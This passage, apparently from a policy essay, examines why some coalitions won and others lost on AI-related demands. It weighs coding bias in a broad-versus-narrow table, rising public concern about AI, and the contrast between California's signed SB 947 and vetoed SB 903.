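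Knowing how each case ended can bias whoever fills in such a table toward calling the successful demands narrow. The ban on live facial recognition counts as broad here because it would have left police no other way to spot a wanted person in a crowd in real time. Someone else could reasonably call it narrow, since Parliament's version still let police search recorded footage. The table would then have two narrow demands that failed.

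Public concern about AI may help explain many of the successes. It has risen over the years when most of the coalitions won, and doctors or writers might have failed with the same demands in 2016. The data centre fights also reflect this concern. In an October 2026 poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centres. But concern can't be enough on its own, since the Kids Online Safety Act has stalled despite a 91–3 vote in the Senate.

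Comparing decisions made at the same time removes some of that difficulty. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 947 and vetoed SB 903. Both bills were narrow, and voters were equally worried about AI at the time. The unions behind SB 947 could threaten to withhold support from a presidential campaign, while the psychologists and therapists behind SB 903 could make no comparable threat.
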